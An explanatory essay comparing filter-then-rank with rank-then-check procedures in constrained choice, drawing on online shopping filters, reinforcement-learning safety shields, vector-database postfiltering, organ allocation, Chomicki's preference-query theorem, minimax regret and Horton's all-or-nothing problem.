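# Checking permission before or after ranking by utility: when both orders select the same action

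## What are the two orders of checking and ranking?

Constrained choice means picking the best of the options that a rule permits. It requires a score that ranks the options and a test that separates the permitted ones from the forbidden ones. A chooser can apply the test first and rank the options that pass, or rank all the options first and then apply the test. Economists, database engineers and designers of safe robots all face this choice of order, and they disagree about whether it matters, partly because they use the same words for different procedures.

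An online shopper can check products against a requirement before or after ranking them. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (Oliva and Zahn, 2018) presents a formal model of the filter and sort buttons on a shop's website. A shopper who wants the cheapest book with an average rating of at least 3 can filter by rating first, then sort the remaining books by price and take the first. A shopper who wants a good, cheap hard disk with a capacity of at least one gigabyte has to rank first if the shop has no filter for capacity. This shopper can sort the disks by rating and price, then read down the list and stop at the first disk that is large enough.

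The *menu* is the finite set of options from which the chooser must pick one. Each option x has a *utility* u(x), a number that is higher for better options. The *permission check* is a yes-or-no test of whether an option is permitted, and no amount of utility can make a forbidden option permitted. The assumption for now is that an option's utility and permission don't depend on what else is on the menu. In *filter-then-rank*, the chooser removes every forbidden option and then picks the highest-utility option left.

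Take a menu of eight options, a to h.

| Option | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Permitted? | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Filter-then-rank checks all eight options, keeps d, f and g, compares their utilities of 7, 5 and 4, and returns d. Two numbers describe how hard this menu is for anyone who ranks before checking. The *pass rate*, the share of options that pass the permission check, is 3/8. *r\** is the position of the best permitted option in the ranking of the whole menu. Three forbidden options rank above d, so r\* = 4.

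### Three procedures that rank first

*Rank-then-filter* is a family of procedures that rank the options first and check them afterwards. They differ in what happens when the top option fails the check, which people have handled in at least three ways.

*Choose-then-check* takes the highest-ranked option, checks it, and returns nothing if it is forbidden. On the example menu, it takes a, finds it forbidden, and stops without checking d, which ranks three places lower.

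A *full scan*, which the disk buyer used, goes down the complete ranking and returns the first option that passes. It rejects a, b and c, accepts d on the fourth check, and stops without checking e to h.

The *top-k check* checks only the k highest-ranked options and returns the best one that passes. With k = 3, it returns nothing because none of a, b and c passes. With k = 4, it returns d.

| Procedure | Options scored | Options checked | Returns |
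|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-then-rank | 3 | 8 | d |
| Choose-then-check | 8 | 1 | nothing |
| Full scan | 8 | 4 | d |
| Top-k check, k = 3 | 8 | 3 | nothing |
| Top-k check, k = 4 | 8 | 4 | d |

Choose-then-check, the top-k check and the full scan are the same procedure with different stopping points. Choose-then-check is a top-k check with k = 1, and a full scan is a top-k check with k as large as the menu. On this menu, the order makes no difference if ranking first is followed by a full scan, but ranking first throws away good options if the check stops earlier, so people who seem to disagree about whether the order matters may have different versions in mind.

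Returning nothing is often not an option. A car on the road, for example, has to do something in the next second. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, used the phrase "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Designers therefore tend to add a fallback, which can change the result as much as the order does. In Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, a choice function takes a non-empty menu and must return a non-empty part of it. Filter-then-rank is therefore not a choice function on a menu such as {a, b, c}, where it has nothing to return. On the same menu, the scan that Oliva and Zahn define would return c, because it takes the last item when none is satisfactory. The full scan defined above has no such rule and returns nothing.

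The confusion is easy to see in the literature on shielding. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and a shield stops it from taking unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield removes the unsafe actions from the list before the agent picks, which is filtering first. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent picks and replaces it if it is unsafe, which is choose-then-check with a fallback. The replacement can be any safe action, as long as it is always the same one in the same situation. In the same section, though, the agent may also give the shield a ranking of anywhere from one action to all of them. The shield then executes the first safe action in the ranking and uses the fallback only if every ranked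 action is unsafe. With a partial ranking this is a top-k check with a fallback, and with a complete one it is a full scan.

So "post-posed shielding" covers all three procedures, which can lead to different actions on the eight-option menu. If the agent submits only a, the shield rejects it and substitutes its fixed safe action. That action might be d, with a utility of 7, but it might equally be g, with a utility of 4. The shield uses the same fallback if the agent submits a, b and c. If the agent submits four or more options in order, it gets d.

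According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post-posed shield may degrade performance by forcing a safe but suboptimal policy. This criticism is fair for the design discussed there, in which the shield replaces an action that fails the check with one from a proven fallback controller. It does not apply to a shield that works down a complete ranking of actions until one passes, at least for a single choice from a fixed menu.

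Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, brought the distinction into machine ethics, where the check concerns moral permissibility. The running example is a delivery robot that must not push people off a narrow bridge. Dargasz uses the shorter names pre-shield and post-shield, and treats the ranked list as a variation on the post-shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses the same names differently: a pre-shield acts on the agent during training, and a post-shield acts only after training. Post-shielded agents there can perform worse because they may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps overriding. This finding concerns what an agent learned and when, so it doesn't settle any question about the order of checking and ranking within one decision.

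A similar confusion exists among database engineers who work on vector search, in which a database stores items such as texts or images as lists of numbers and looks for the items whose numbers are closest to those of a query. Closeness corresponds to utility. Users often add a condition, for instance that a film must be in Korean, which corresponds to the permission check. Elastic's *Vector search filtering* defines postfiltering as applying the condition after the search has found the k most similar items, so the word there means only a top-k check.

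pgvector, an open-source extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, works this way by default when it uses an approximate index (a structure that finds close items quickly without comparing them all). According to the copy of its manual hosted by pgEdge, one type of index supplies 40 candidates by default, so a condition that 10% of the rows satisfy leaves about 4 results on average. A user who asked for ten results gets about four, even though thousands of rows in the table may qualify. This is the k = 3 line of the table above on a larger scale. A developer's blog post about another database, *Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses*, calls post-filtering "broken" because queries return too few results, and often none, without warning. The complaint is justified, but the problem comes from truncating the list before filtering it, not from ranking first.

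The later history of pgvector bears this out. Version 0.8.0 added a remedy for what PostgreSQL's *pgvector 0.8.0 released* calls "overfiltering", and the remedy still ranks first. As pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains, the software can now go back for more candidates until enough of them satisfy the condition or it reaches a set cap. With a generous cap this comes close to a full scan. (Only close, because the index is approximate and one of the two settings lets results arrive slightly out of order.)

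### What "the same choice" can mean

To ask whether two procedures agree, one has to fix what counts as agreement, and there are several candidates.

In the simplest sense, the two orders agree when both return the same action. On the example menu, filter-then-rank and the full scan both return d. They also agree if no option is permitted and both return nothing.

Requiring both procedures to return the same action is too strict when actions tie. Suppose the utility of f rises from 5 to 7, so that d and f are equally good and both permitted. One procedure may return d and the other f only because of the order in which a programmer listed them. It would be odd to call this a disagreement about what is best. It is more natural to compare sets and require both procedures to identify {d, f} as the best permitted actions. Gray's definition of the best options also produces a set, since it collects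 every option that is at least as good as all the others. To return the whole set, a full scan has to continue after its first success. It accepts d, then f, and can stop at e, whose utility of 6 is lower.

Those who need a single action can instead use the same tie-breaking rule in both procedures. Oliva and Zahn require that sorting and filtering both leave tied items in their original order, which makes the first item on the final list well defined. They also treat two products as equivalent if they match on every attribute the shop displays. Two disks with the same price and rating are then interchangeable for a buyer who cares only about those two attributes.

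Procedures that pick at random need a third standard, because two runs of the same procedure can return different actions. Two such procedures are the same if they give every action the same probability. Suppose an agent picks from the eight options with probabilities proportional to their utilities. The utilities sum to 52, so d has probability 7/52. Filtering first has a standard form, which *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses. Its shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, with a default policy for situations in which no action is safe. On the example menu, the permitted utilities sum to 16, so d has probability 7/16, f 5/16 and g 4/16. Another procedure agrees with this one only if it produces those three probabilities. Drawing once from the original eight and then checking does not, since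 d is selected with probability 7/52 (about 13%) and the check rejects the drawn action about 69% of the time, leaving no action selected.

Two procedures can meet one of these standards without meeting another. If they break ties differently, they agree on the best set but disagree on the action. A procedure that always returns d agrees with the masked agent above on what is permitted but matches none of its probabilities.

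### Why anyone would rank first, or filter first

If the aim is to choose the best permitted option, filter-then-rank follows it directly. People use other methods mostly because checks take time. On the example menu, filter-then-rank took eight checks and the full scan took four. That difference is negligible if a check takes a microsecond, but if each check takes an expert an hour, the full scan saves four hours.

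Organ transplantation uses checks both before and after ranking. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) runs the computer system that matches donor organs to patients in the United States. Under OPTN's *Policy 3* (2012), a rulebook of the national transplant network, the system eliminates patients whose size or blood type is incompatible with the donor's and then ranks those who remain. UNOS's *How we match organs* describes the same sequence. These checks need only data that the computer already holds, so it can quickly run them on everyone first. A transplant team has to judge whether a particular organ suits a particular patient, which takes longer. According to UNOS's *Is it really a list*, each team has one hour to decide, and a declined organ goes to the next patient in the ranking until a team accepts. The allocation therefore filters with the quick checks, ranks, and then does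 a full scan with the slow ones.

Scoring can instead take more computation than checking permission, which favors filtering first. Elastic notes that comparing vectors takes a lot of computation, while databases have efficient structures for looking up ordinary attributes such as language or date. On the example menu, filtering first leaves three options to score instead of eight.

Sometimes the order depends mainly on which parts of the system can be changed. The disk buyer could not filter by capacity because the shop offered no button for it. Alshiekh and colleagues say the big advantage of post-posed shielding is that it works with an agent that has finished training and has a fixed policy, because the agent needs no information about the shield. A preemptive shield needs an agent that can take a list of safe actions and choose from it.

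Sometimes the law prescribes the order. Los Angeles County's *Good for Your Business and Our Community* explains that under California's Fair Chance Act, most employers with five or more employees may not ask about an applicant's criminal record until they have made a conditional job offer. They may then run the check, but they must assess the applicant's history individually before withdrawing the offer. An employer who withdraws it and leaves the post empty is using choose-then-check, while one who moves on to the next-ranked candidate, and continues until someone passes, is doing a full scan.

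## When must both orders select the same action?

On the eight-option menu, filter-then-rank and the full scan both returned d. They return the same option on every menu, however long, if six conditions hold:

1. Both procedures start from the same menu.
2. Each option has one score, which stays the same when other options join or leave the menu.
3. Each option gets one verdict from the permission check, whenever the check runs and whatever else is on the menu.
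4. Both procedures break ties by the same fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.
5. The scan continues until it reaches a permitted option or the end of the menu.
6. Both procedures do the same thing when nothing is permitted.

The scores and the tie-breaking rule together put the options in a single order without ties. Removing some options doesn't change the order of the rest, because neither the scores nor the rule depends on the removed options. Let P be the set of permitted options, which is the same for both procedures because they have the same menu and the same verdicts.

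If P is empty, filter-then-rank has nothing to rank and the scan finds no permitted option, so both do whatever they do when nothing is permitted. If P is not empty, let x be the option in P that comes first in the ranking. Filter-then-rank returns x. Any option the scan reaches before x ranks above x, so it can't belong to P and the scan rejects it. The scan then reaches x and accepts it.

Since x is at position r\*, the scan needs exactly r\* checks, which is four on the example menu. The proof depends only on the order of the options, so the sizes of the utility gaps between them don't matter.

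Oliva and Zahn prove the same result for lists in a different way, by showing that filtering and sorting a list in either order gives the same list. A shopper using a series of filters and sorts could therefore apply all the filters first and see the same results. Taking the first item of a filtered list then gives the same item as scanning the unfiltered list for the first one that passes. Their proposition excludes lists in which nothing passes. On those lists, their scan falls back to the last item, which violates the sixth condition.

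### Ties broken too early

The two orders can select different actions when a procedure breaks ties before the permission check and discards the other tied options. Suppose the utility of d rises from 7 to 8, so that d ties with c, which is forbidden. A programmer who treats options with equal utility as interchangeable keeps only the alphabetically first option at each score. This keeps c and drops d. The scan then rejects a, b, c and e, and returns f, with a utility of 5. Filter-then-rank removes c before breaking ties and returns d, with a utility of 8.

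The programmer wrongly assumed that options with equal utility are equally permitted. The disk buyer could make the same mistake with two disks that match on price and rating but not on capacity. The programmer can fix this by keeping all tied options on the list and using the tie-breaking rule only to choose which to check first. The scan then rejects c and accepts d.

The rule must also order any two tied options the same way on a short list as on a long one. Alphabetical order guarantees this, but a fresh coin toss doesn't, and neither do some common sorting algorithms, which can swap tied items depending on what else is in the list. Oliva and Zahn's requirement that tied items keep their original order excludes these algorithms.

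No tie-breaking rule is necessary if both procedures return the whole set of best permitted options. The rest of the proof is then unchanged.

### Checking only the winner

Choose-then-check checks only the top-ranked option and doesn't move down the ranking if that option is forbidden. On a single menu with a strict ranking (one without ties), it agrees with filter-then-rank if the top option is permitted, since both return it, or if no option is permitted, since both return nothing. Otherwise, the top option is forbidden but a lower one is permitted, so filter-then-rank returns an option and choose-then-check returns nothing. In that case, a fallback, such as the fixed safe action that some shields substitute, restores agreement only if it is the best permitted option.

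Designers rarely know which menus will come up, so they need to know which checks are safe to postpone on *every* menu. Database researchers worked this out because queries often run faster when the software removes rows early, which it may do only if the answer stays the same.

Chomicki (2002) gave the exact condition in *Preference Queries*. Here x ≻ y means "x is preferred to y". The *winnow* of a menu keeps each option unless another option on the menu is preferred to it. If preferences come from utilities, x ≻ y means u(x) > u(y), and the winnow keeps the options with the highest utility. Chomicki also allows preferences under which some pairs of options are not comparable, so that neither is preferred to the other.

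If every option preferred to a permitted option is also permitted, then checking permission before or after the winnow gives the same set on every menu. The converse holds if no option is preferred to itself.

To prove it, compare what each order keeps:

- Checking last keeps t if t is permitted and nothing on the menu is preferred to t.
- Checking first keeps t if t is permitted and nothing *permitted* on the menu is preferred to t.

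If no option is preferred to t, then no permitted option is preferred to t. So checking permission first keeps every option that checking it last keeps, whether or not the condition holds. Checking last can lose options that checking first keeps.

Suppose the condition holds and checking first keeps t. If some option s on the menu were preferred to t, then s would be permitted too, because t is. But then checking first would have dropped t. So no option on the menu is preferred to t, and checking last keeps t as well.

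For the converse, suppose the condition fails, so that some forbidden option x is preferred to some permitted option y. On the menu {x, y}, checking first removes x and keeps y. If the check comes last, the winnow removes y because x is preferred to it, and the check then removes x because it is forbidden, which leaves nothing. So whenever the condition fails, the two orders disagree on some menu of two options. This assumes that y is not preferred to itself, since otherwise the winnow would remove y even when it stands alone, and both orders would return nothing.

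The proof printed in 2002 has a misprint. Chomicki writes C1 for the permission check and C2 for the preference. The line that describes checking first requires C2(t′) of a rival option t′, but a preference compares two options, so C2 can't apply to t′ alone. The line should require C1(t′), which means that the rival is permitted. Chomicki corrected the symbol in the journal version, *Preference Formulas in Relational Queries* (2003).

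### Cheap books and expensive books

Chomicki illustrates the theorem with a table of offers for three books. One offer is preferred to another if both are for the same book and the first is cheaper.

| Book | Vendor | Price | Cheapest offer for its book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BooksForLess | $14.75 | no |
| 1 | LowestPrices | $13.50 | yes |
| 1 | Quality Books | $18.80 | no |
| 2 | BooksForLess | $7.30 | yes |
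| 3 | LowestPrices | $21.88 | yes |

The check "price under $15" meets the condition, because any offer cheaper than one under $15 is also under $15. Both orders return the offers at $13.50 and $7.30.

The check "price over $15" violates the condition, because an offer over $15 can lose to an offer for the same book at $15 or less. Checking first leaves the offers at $18.80 and $21.88, and the winnow keeps both because they are for different books. Checking last starts from the cheapest offer for each of the three books and keeps only the one at $21.88. The $18.80 offer from Quality Books is dropped because a cheaper offer for the same book beat it and then failed the check. The query returns one valid row, with no sign that another is missing.

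Checking for one particular book also gives the same result before or after the winnow, even though the check doesn't involve price. An offer can be preferred only to another offer for the same book, so any offer preferred to one that passes the check also passes it.

The theorem applies to a check that evaluates each option on its own. When Chomicki applies a preference for high salary and a preference for long service in turn to a table of employees, the employee who is left depends on the order.

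Kießling and Hafenrichter (2003), in *Algebraic Optimization of Relational Preference Queries*, give the same condition as Chomicki. They call it "rather strong" and note that queries often violate it. They list cases where it holds, all with a threshold on the quantity being ranked: the lowest value under a ceiling, and the highest value above a floor. It usually fails when the check concerns something else. For example, the cheapest disk may be too small, so checking for "at least one gigabyte" before or after choosing the cheapest can select different disks.

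Software can test the condition without looking at the data, because the condition involves only the check and the preference. Chomicki shows that if both are plain comparisons joined by "and", the test takes time at most quadratic in the length of the two formulas.

### One menu or every menu

The two orders can select the same action from a menu even when Chomicki's condition fails. Suppose a is preferred to b and b to c, and only b is forbidden. The condition fails because b is preferred to the permitted option c. Both orders still return a from the menu {a, b, c}. They disagree only on {b, c}.

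Kießling and Hafenrichter word their theorem as an "if and only if" about a single table. With that wording, the "only if" half is false, and the menu {a, b, c} is a counterexample. The "only if" half is true if the theorem is stated for all tables, as Chomicki's is.

For a single menu, the proof above yields a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient. The two orders agree exactly when every permitted option that loses to something on the menu also loses to something permitted. On {a, b, c}, option c loses to both a and b, so both orders remove it. If the ranking is strict, the condition is that the top option must be permitted unless no option is. The general condition is less useful to a designer than Chomicki's because testing it requires checking permission for much of the menu, which choose-then-check was meant to avoid.

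Sometimes only certain menus can occur, so the two orders need to agree only on those. Databases, for example, often enforce *integrity constraints*, rules that the rows of a table must obey. Chomicki gives the example that no employee may earn more than their manager. His *Semantic Optimization Techniques for Preference Queries* extends the theorem to such tables. The two orders agree on every table that obeys the rules if the condition holds for every two rows that can occur together in such a table.

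If all vendors must charge the same price for the same book, no offer beats another. The winnow then keeps every row, so even the filter "price over $15" gives the same result before or after the winnow. In a less trivial case, no smaller disk in a shop has a higher rating than a larger one. A buyer who wants the highest-rated disk of at least one gigabyte can then choose by rating first and check the size afterwards. Any disk rated higher than a permitted one is at least as large, so it is permitted too.

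Chomicki states only this direction, but the converse also holds for the kind of rule he considers, again provided that no option is preferred to itself. A table that satisfies such a rule still satisfies it after rows are deleted. So if a forbidden row and a less preferred permitted row can occur in the same table, they can also be the only two rows in a table, and the two orders then give different results.

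The converse can fail if a particular option must be on every menu. If every menu must include a, as above, the two orders always agree, even though b is forbidden and ranks above c.

### When options can't be put in a single ranking

The proof for the full scan assumed that the options form a single ranking. Preferences often don't. Chomicki's book offers are an example, and no scores can represent them. The offer for book 2 is neither better nor worse than any offer for book 1, so it would need the same score as each of them. Those three offers would then have equal scores, although one is preferred to another. Preferences of this kind form a *partial order* if they are transitive and no option is preferred to itself. (Transitive means that if x is preferred to y and y to z, then x is preferred to z.)

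Partial orders also arise when there are two criteria and no agreed way to trade one against the other. Suppose a traveler wants a cheap hotel with a high rating and needs wheelchair access. The traveler prefers one hotel to another if it is at least as good on both price and rating and better on at least one.

| Hotel | Price | Rating | Wheelchair access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 | 3.0 | yes |
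| Birch | $90 | 4.5 | no |
| Cedar | $100 | 4.2 | yes |
| Elm | $110 | 4.0 | yes |

Birch is cheaper than Cedar and Elm and has a higher rating than either. Alder is cheaper still but has the lowest rating, so Alder and Birch are not comparable. The winnow of the whole menu is {Alder, Birch}, and checking access afterwards leaves only Alder. Checking access first removes Birch, and since Cedar still beats Elm, the result is {Alder, Cedar}. A traveler who checks last would conclude that Alder, rated 3.0, is the only accessible hotel worth considering, and would miss Cedar, rated 4.2.

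With a partial order, checking permission last can find some of the best permitted options and miss others. This can't happen with utility scores. If at least one of the options tied for the top score is permitted, checking last finds all the best permitted options. If none is permitted, it finds nothing, so the failure is at least visible.

Checking permission after ranking can also leave no options. In an example from Kießling and Hafenrichter, a buyer can spend at most €35,000 and would like a BMW or a Porsche, about three years old and not red. One of the seven cars in the database is a black three-year-old Porsche that costs €40,000. It satisfies all three wishes and each of the other cars fails at least one, so the Porsche beats them all under the preference used for the hotels, extended to three criteria. Checking the price after ranking would then reject the only car left. Kießling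 and Hafenrichter remove the Porsche before ranking and get two answers at €30,000 each, a blue four-year-old BMW and a yellow three-year-old Fiat.

For partial orders, the full scan has a counterpart that takes the winnow of the menu, checks the options in it, deletes those that fail, and repeats until every option in the winnow passes. In the hotel example, the first round checks Alder and Birch and deletes Birch. The winnow of the remaining menu is {Alder, Cedar}, Cedar passes, and the procedure stops without checking Elm.

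This procedure always gives the same result as checking first if the menu is finite and the preference is a partial order. Any option that loses to something also loses to some option in the winnow, which we can find by moving to a better option until there is none. When the procedure stops, everything in the winnow is permitted, so each option outside it loses to a permitted option and would also have been dropped by checking first.

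### A check that never changes the choice

With a strict ranking, Chomicki's condition means that no forbidden option ranks above a permitted one. If a menu contains a permitted option, the top option is therefore permitted, and the chooser would have picked it without any check. Otherwise, there is nothing to pick. So the check can cancel a choice but never change it to a different option. In Chomicki's table, the limit changes nothing if the cheapest offer for a book is less than $15, and if it isn't, no offer for that book meets the limit.

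The same holds for partial orders, where the winnow may contain several options. Under the condition, the check can remove some of these options but can't add new ones. Cedar is an example of an added option, because it enters the result only after Birch is removed.

Ties make the requirement stricter for a procedure that must return a single action. If c and d have the same utility and only d is permitted, c is not preferred to d, so the pair satisfies the condition and both orders return the set {d}. But if the chooser breaks the tie in favor of c before checking, c ranks above a permitted option and choose-then-check returns nothing.

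Choose-then-check agrees with filter-then-rank on every menu only if the permission check never changes which option wins. People mostly add such checks because an attractive option is forbidden and they want the best permitted option instead, but choose-then-check does not select that option.

Someone may still prefer to check last, for instance a buyer who wants the best car on the market or none at all. Preference SQL, a query language described by Kießling and Hafenrichter, supports both orders. It applies conditions in the WHERE clause before comparing the options and conditions in the BUT ONLY clause afterwards. Michael's price limit is in the WHERE clause.

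## What if a score or a permission depends on the other options?

In the proof for the full scan, each option keeps the same score and permission status when other options are added to or removed from the menu. A score or permission that can change when the other options change is *menu-dependent*. If scores are menu-dependent, the two orders can select different actions even when both procedures examine every option. If permissions are menu-dependent, a procedure that shortens the menu before checking can approve a forbidden action.

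### Scores that depend on the menu

Minimax regret is a rule for people who don't know which of several states the world is in and have no probabilities for them. An option's regret in a state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff on the menu in that state. The rule scores each option by its largest regret and picks the option with the lowest score.

Suppose there are two states and three options, and z is forbidden.

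| Option | Payoffs | Regrets on {x, y} | Largest | Regrets on {x, y, z} | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8, 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | 12, 5 | 12 |
| y | 4, 5 | 4, 0 | 4 | 16, 0 | 16 |
| z (forbidden) | 20, 0 | – | – | 0, 5 | 5 |

Filter-then-rank removes z and returns y, which scores 5 to x's 4. The full scan ranks all three options, rejects the top-ranked z, and returns x, which comes second.

Adding z raises the regret of both x and y by 12 in the first state. It doesn't change how they compare in either state: x is 4 better in the first and y is 5 better in the second. But the rule compares only each option's largest regret, and with z on the menu, x and y both have their largest regret in the first state, where x is better. The payoff of z in the first state is 20, but any payoff above 9 would be enough to rank x above y.

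If the chooser could never have taken z, y is the better answer, because it makes little sense to regret missing a payoff that was never on offer. In that case, the chooser should calculate regrets from the permitted options alone, which means filtering before ranking. Rules that score an option only by its own payoffs don't have this problem. For example, y beats x on both worst payoff (4 against 0) and average payoff (4.5 against 4), whether or not z is included.

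Recomputing the scores after each rejection does not always fix the scan. It worked for the hotels, where preferences formed a partial order. It also works on this menu, where the scan rejects z, recomputes the regrets of x and y, and returns y. But suppose the forbidden option is instead w, which yields 20 in the first state and −20 in the second. The largest regrets are then 12 for x, 16 for y and 25 for w. The loop checks x first, finds it permitted, and returns it, while filter-then-rank still returns y. Because w ranks last, the loop stops before rejecting it, so w still affects the regrets that put x ahead of y.

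Methods that combine several criteria can have the same problem. One common method rescales each criterion so that the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, then takes a weighted sum. Suppose a delivery firm gives range a weight of 0.6 and load a weight of 0.4, and is not permitted to buy van C.

| Van | Range | Load | Score on {A, B} | Score on {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 km | 900 kg | 0.60 | 0.15 |
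| B | 200 km | 1,000 kg | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C (forbidden) | 600 km | 900 kg | – | 0.60 |

Filtering first selects A, but ranking all three and then removing C selects B. C's long range stretches the scale, so the 100 km difference between A and B counts for less. Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*. The firm can prevent it by fixing the scales in advance, say from 0 to 600 km and from 0 to 1,000 kg. A then scores 0.66 and B scores 0.60 with or without C, so both orders select A. The orders always agree when the scales are fixed, but someone has to justify the endpoints, since other endpoints could favor B.

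### Permissions that depend on the menu

*Contraction consistency*, a standard condition in choice theory that Amartya Sen called property alpha, requires that an option permitted on a menu stay permitted on every smaller menu that contains it. Under this condition, adding options to a menu can therefore make a permitted option forbidden but cannot make a forbidden option permitted.

Sen gave examples of sensible people who violate it. They first narrow the menu to the options their self-imposed rules permit, then choose the best of those. One such rule is never to take the largest slice of cake. A polite guest who likes cake takes the small slice when the plate holds a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if there is also a large one. The rule permits the medium slice only when a larger one is available.

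Even so, the two orders agree if the guest judges every slice against the full plate. Filter-then-rank and the full scan both reject the large slice and select the medium one. They disagree only if someone applies the rule again after removing a slice. If a scan deletes the large slice and then compares the medium slice only with those left, it rejects the medium slice as the largest, and the guest gets the small one.

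Sen also argued that preferences may depend on who chooses. A guest may be delighted when the host offers the most comfortable chair but unwilling to rush over and take it. A permission check whose only input is the chairs cannot express a rule like this.

Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem" (2017) is a different kind of menu-dependence. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) restates it with a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, lose your arms saving one child, or lose your arms saving both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because you could save both with the same sacrifice. But if saving both were not an option, saving one would be admirable.

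Saving one child is therefore permitted on the menu {nothing, one} but forbidden on {nothing, one, two}. This violates Sen's property beta, which requires that if two options are both permitted on a menu, adding more options must leave both permitted or neither. Here, adding the option of saving two leaves doing nothing permitted but makes saving one forbidden. Contraction consistency still holds, because doing nothing and saving two, the options permitted on the longer menu, are each permitted on any shorter menu that includes them.

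The difference matters when someone checks an option against only part of the menu. If a rule satisfies contraction consistency, as Horton's verdicts do, the only error a partial menu can cause is to make a forbidden option look permitted. Under the cake rule, a partial menu can make a permitted option look forbidden. If a verdict never changes in either direction, it is the same as on a menu containing only that option, so it depends on that option alone, as the proof for the full scan required.

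### Redescribing the options

Some philosophers reply that these examples describe the acts incompletely. They count taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate as a different act from taking it when a larger one remains. The guest always refuses the first and may always do the second. Since the two acts never appear on the same menu, the guest's choices can't violate contraction consistency.

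If an option's description may include the whole menu, the condition is empty, because no option ever appears on two menus and any pattern of choice counts as consistent. A defender can limit descriptions to plain facts that the chooser's rule mentions. "Is the largest slice on the plate" is allowed, but "is rude to take" is not, because it already contains the verdict. This limit seems reasonable, although it requires knowing the rule before describing the options.

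Horton's case allows the same treatment. Saving one child is described as "saving everyone who can be saved" if only one can be saved, and as "saving one and letting the other die for nothing" if both can. The verdict on each description then stays the same whatever the other options are.

Under other redescriptions, permission still depends on the other options. Edward (2022), in *A compensatory solution to the all-or-nothing problem*, denies that "doing nothing" accurately describes a permissible option. This is meant to avoid the awkward conclusion that doing nothing is better than saving one, but whether saving one is permissible still depends on what else is available. One can also decide first whether to save anyone and then how many, but at the second step saving one is still wrong only if saving two is possible.

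In software, redescription moves the comparison between options to an earlier step. A program has to look at the whole plate before it can label a slice "largest on the plate." Once it has labeled the options using the full menu, the verdicts are fixed and the full scan agrees with filter-then-rank. If it drops options before labeling the rest, the labels may be wrong.

### Do forbidden acts always rank below permitted ones?

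Chomicki's condition implies that choose-then-check is safe if no forbidden option ranks above a permitted one. Philosophers who discuss Horton's case disagree about whether a moral ranking has this property.

In *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, Tucker says that whether an act is permissible depends on the alternatives. On this view, an act is permissible if the *justifying weight* of the reasons for it is at least as great as the *requiring weight* of the reasons for each alternative.

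| Act | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 25 | 0 |
| Save one | 10 | 10 |
| Save two | 20 | 20 |

On the menu {nothing, one}, both acts pass, since 25 is at least 10 and 10 is at least 0. If the menu also includes saving two, doing nothing still passes (25 against 20) but saving one fails (10 against 20). With fixed weights, each new alternative adds one more comparison that an act must pass. Adding alternatives can therefore make a permissible act wrong but can't make a wrong act permissible, so a test of this form always satisfies contraction consistency.

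Tucker then ranks permissible acts above impermissible alternatives. A third kind of weight, which Tucker calls *commending weight*, ranks acts with the same status and favors altruism. Saving one child therefore ranks above doing nothing when those are the only options, but below it when saving two is also possible. The argument for this reversal is that morality would otherwise forbid an act while recommending it over a permitted alternative, and so could not be a coherent guide.

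Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, denies that wrong acts always rank below permissible ones, and traces that idea to picturing permissibility as a bar on a single scale. Muñoz thinks permissibility depends on two separate things: reasons, which make acts better, and *prerogatives*, which justify acts without making them better. Suppose you would lose your arms by saving either one child or two. Your prerogative to keep your arms justifies saving neither child, but it doesn't justify saving one rather than two, because you lose your arms either way. Saving only one can therefore be wrong and still be better than doing nothing.

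Whether Tucker or Muñoz is right, choose-then-check and filter-then-rank select the same act from every menu made of these three acts. On Tucker's ranking, the top act is always permitted if any act is, but only because building the ranking requires settling which acts are permitted, so leaving the check until last saves no work. On Muñoz's ranking, a forbidden act can outrank a permitted one, but saving two is permitted and outranks both whenever it is possible. The two orders can select different acts when the ranking reflects what the chooser wants.

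### When a short list makes a forbidden act look permitted

A rule might permit only the least harmful available option. Suppose option x has a utility of 9 and a harm of 2, and option y has a utility of 3 and a harm of 1. The rule forbids x because y is less harmful, so filter-then-rank returns y. A full scan that compares each option's harm with the whole menu rejects x and also returns y.

Now suppose a program keeps only the option with the highest utility and then looks for the least harmful option remaining. Only x remains, so it passes. Stopping too early therefore returns a forbidden option here, whereas on the eight-option menu it missed a good option and returned nothing.

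A longer shortlist may not help. Suppose four options have utilities of 9, 7, 5 and 3 and harms of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the program keeps the top one, two or three, it selects an option with a harm of 4, 3 or 2 respectively, which looks permitted because it has the least harm on the shortlist. Only the full list gives the correct answer. In general, the result is right only if the k options the program keeps include one with the lowest harm on the full menu. The error is hard to notice because every shortlist has a least harmful option, so the program always returns something.

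The same thing can happen in Horton's case, where the chooser dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. Suppose this person most prefers saving one child, then doing nothing, then saving both. A program that keeps only the top two acts drops saving both, compares saving one with doing nothing, and permits saving one.

Pummer's own solution to the problem helps explain the mistake. It relies on *conditional permissions*, such as "given that you won't save both children, you may save just one." Pummer stresses that you can't infer from this permission, plus the fact that you won't save both, that saving just one is simply permissible. Checking permission on a shortened menu relies on the same inference. The check determines what would be permissible if the missing options were ruled out, but the program uses the result as a permission for the real situation.

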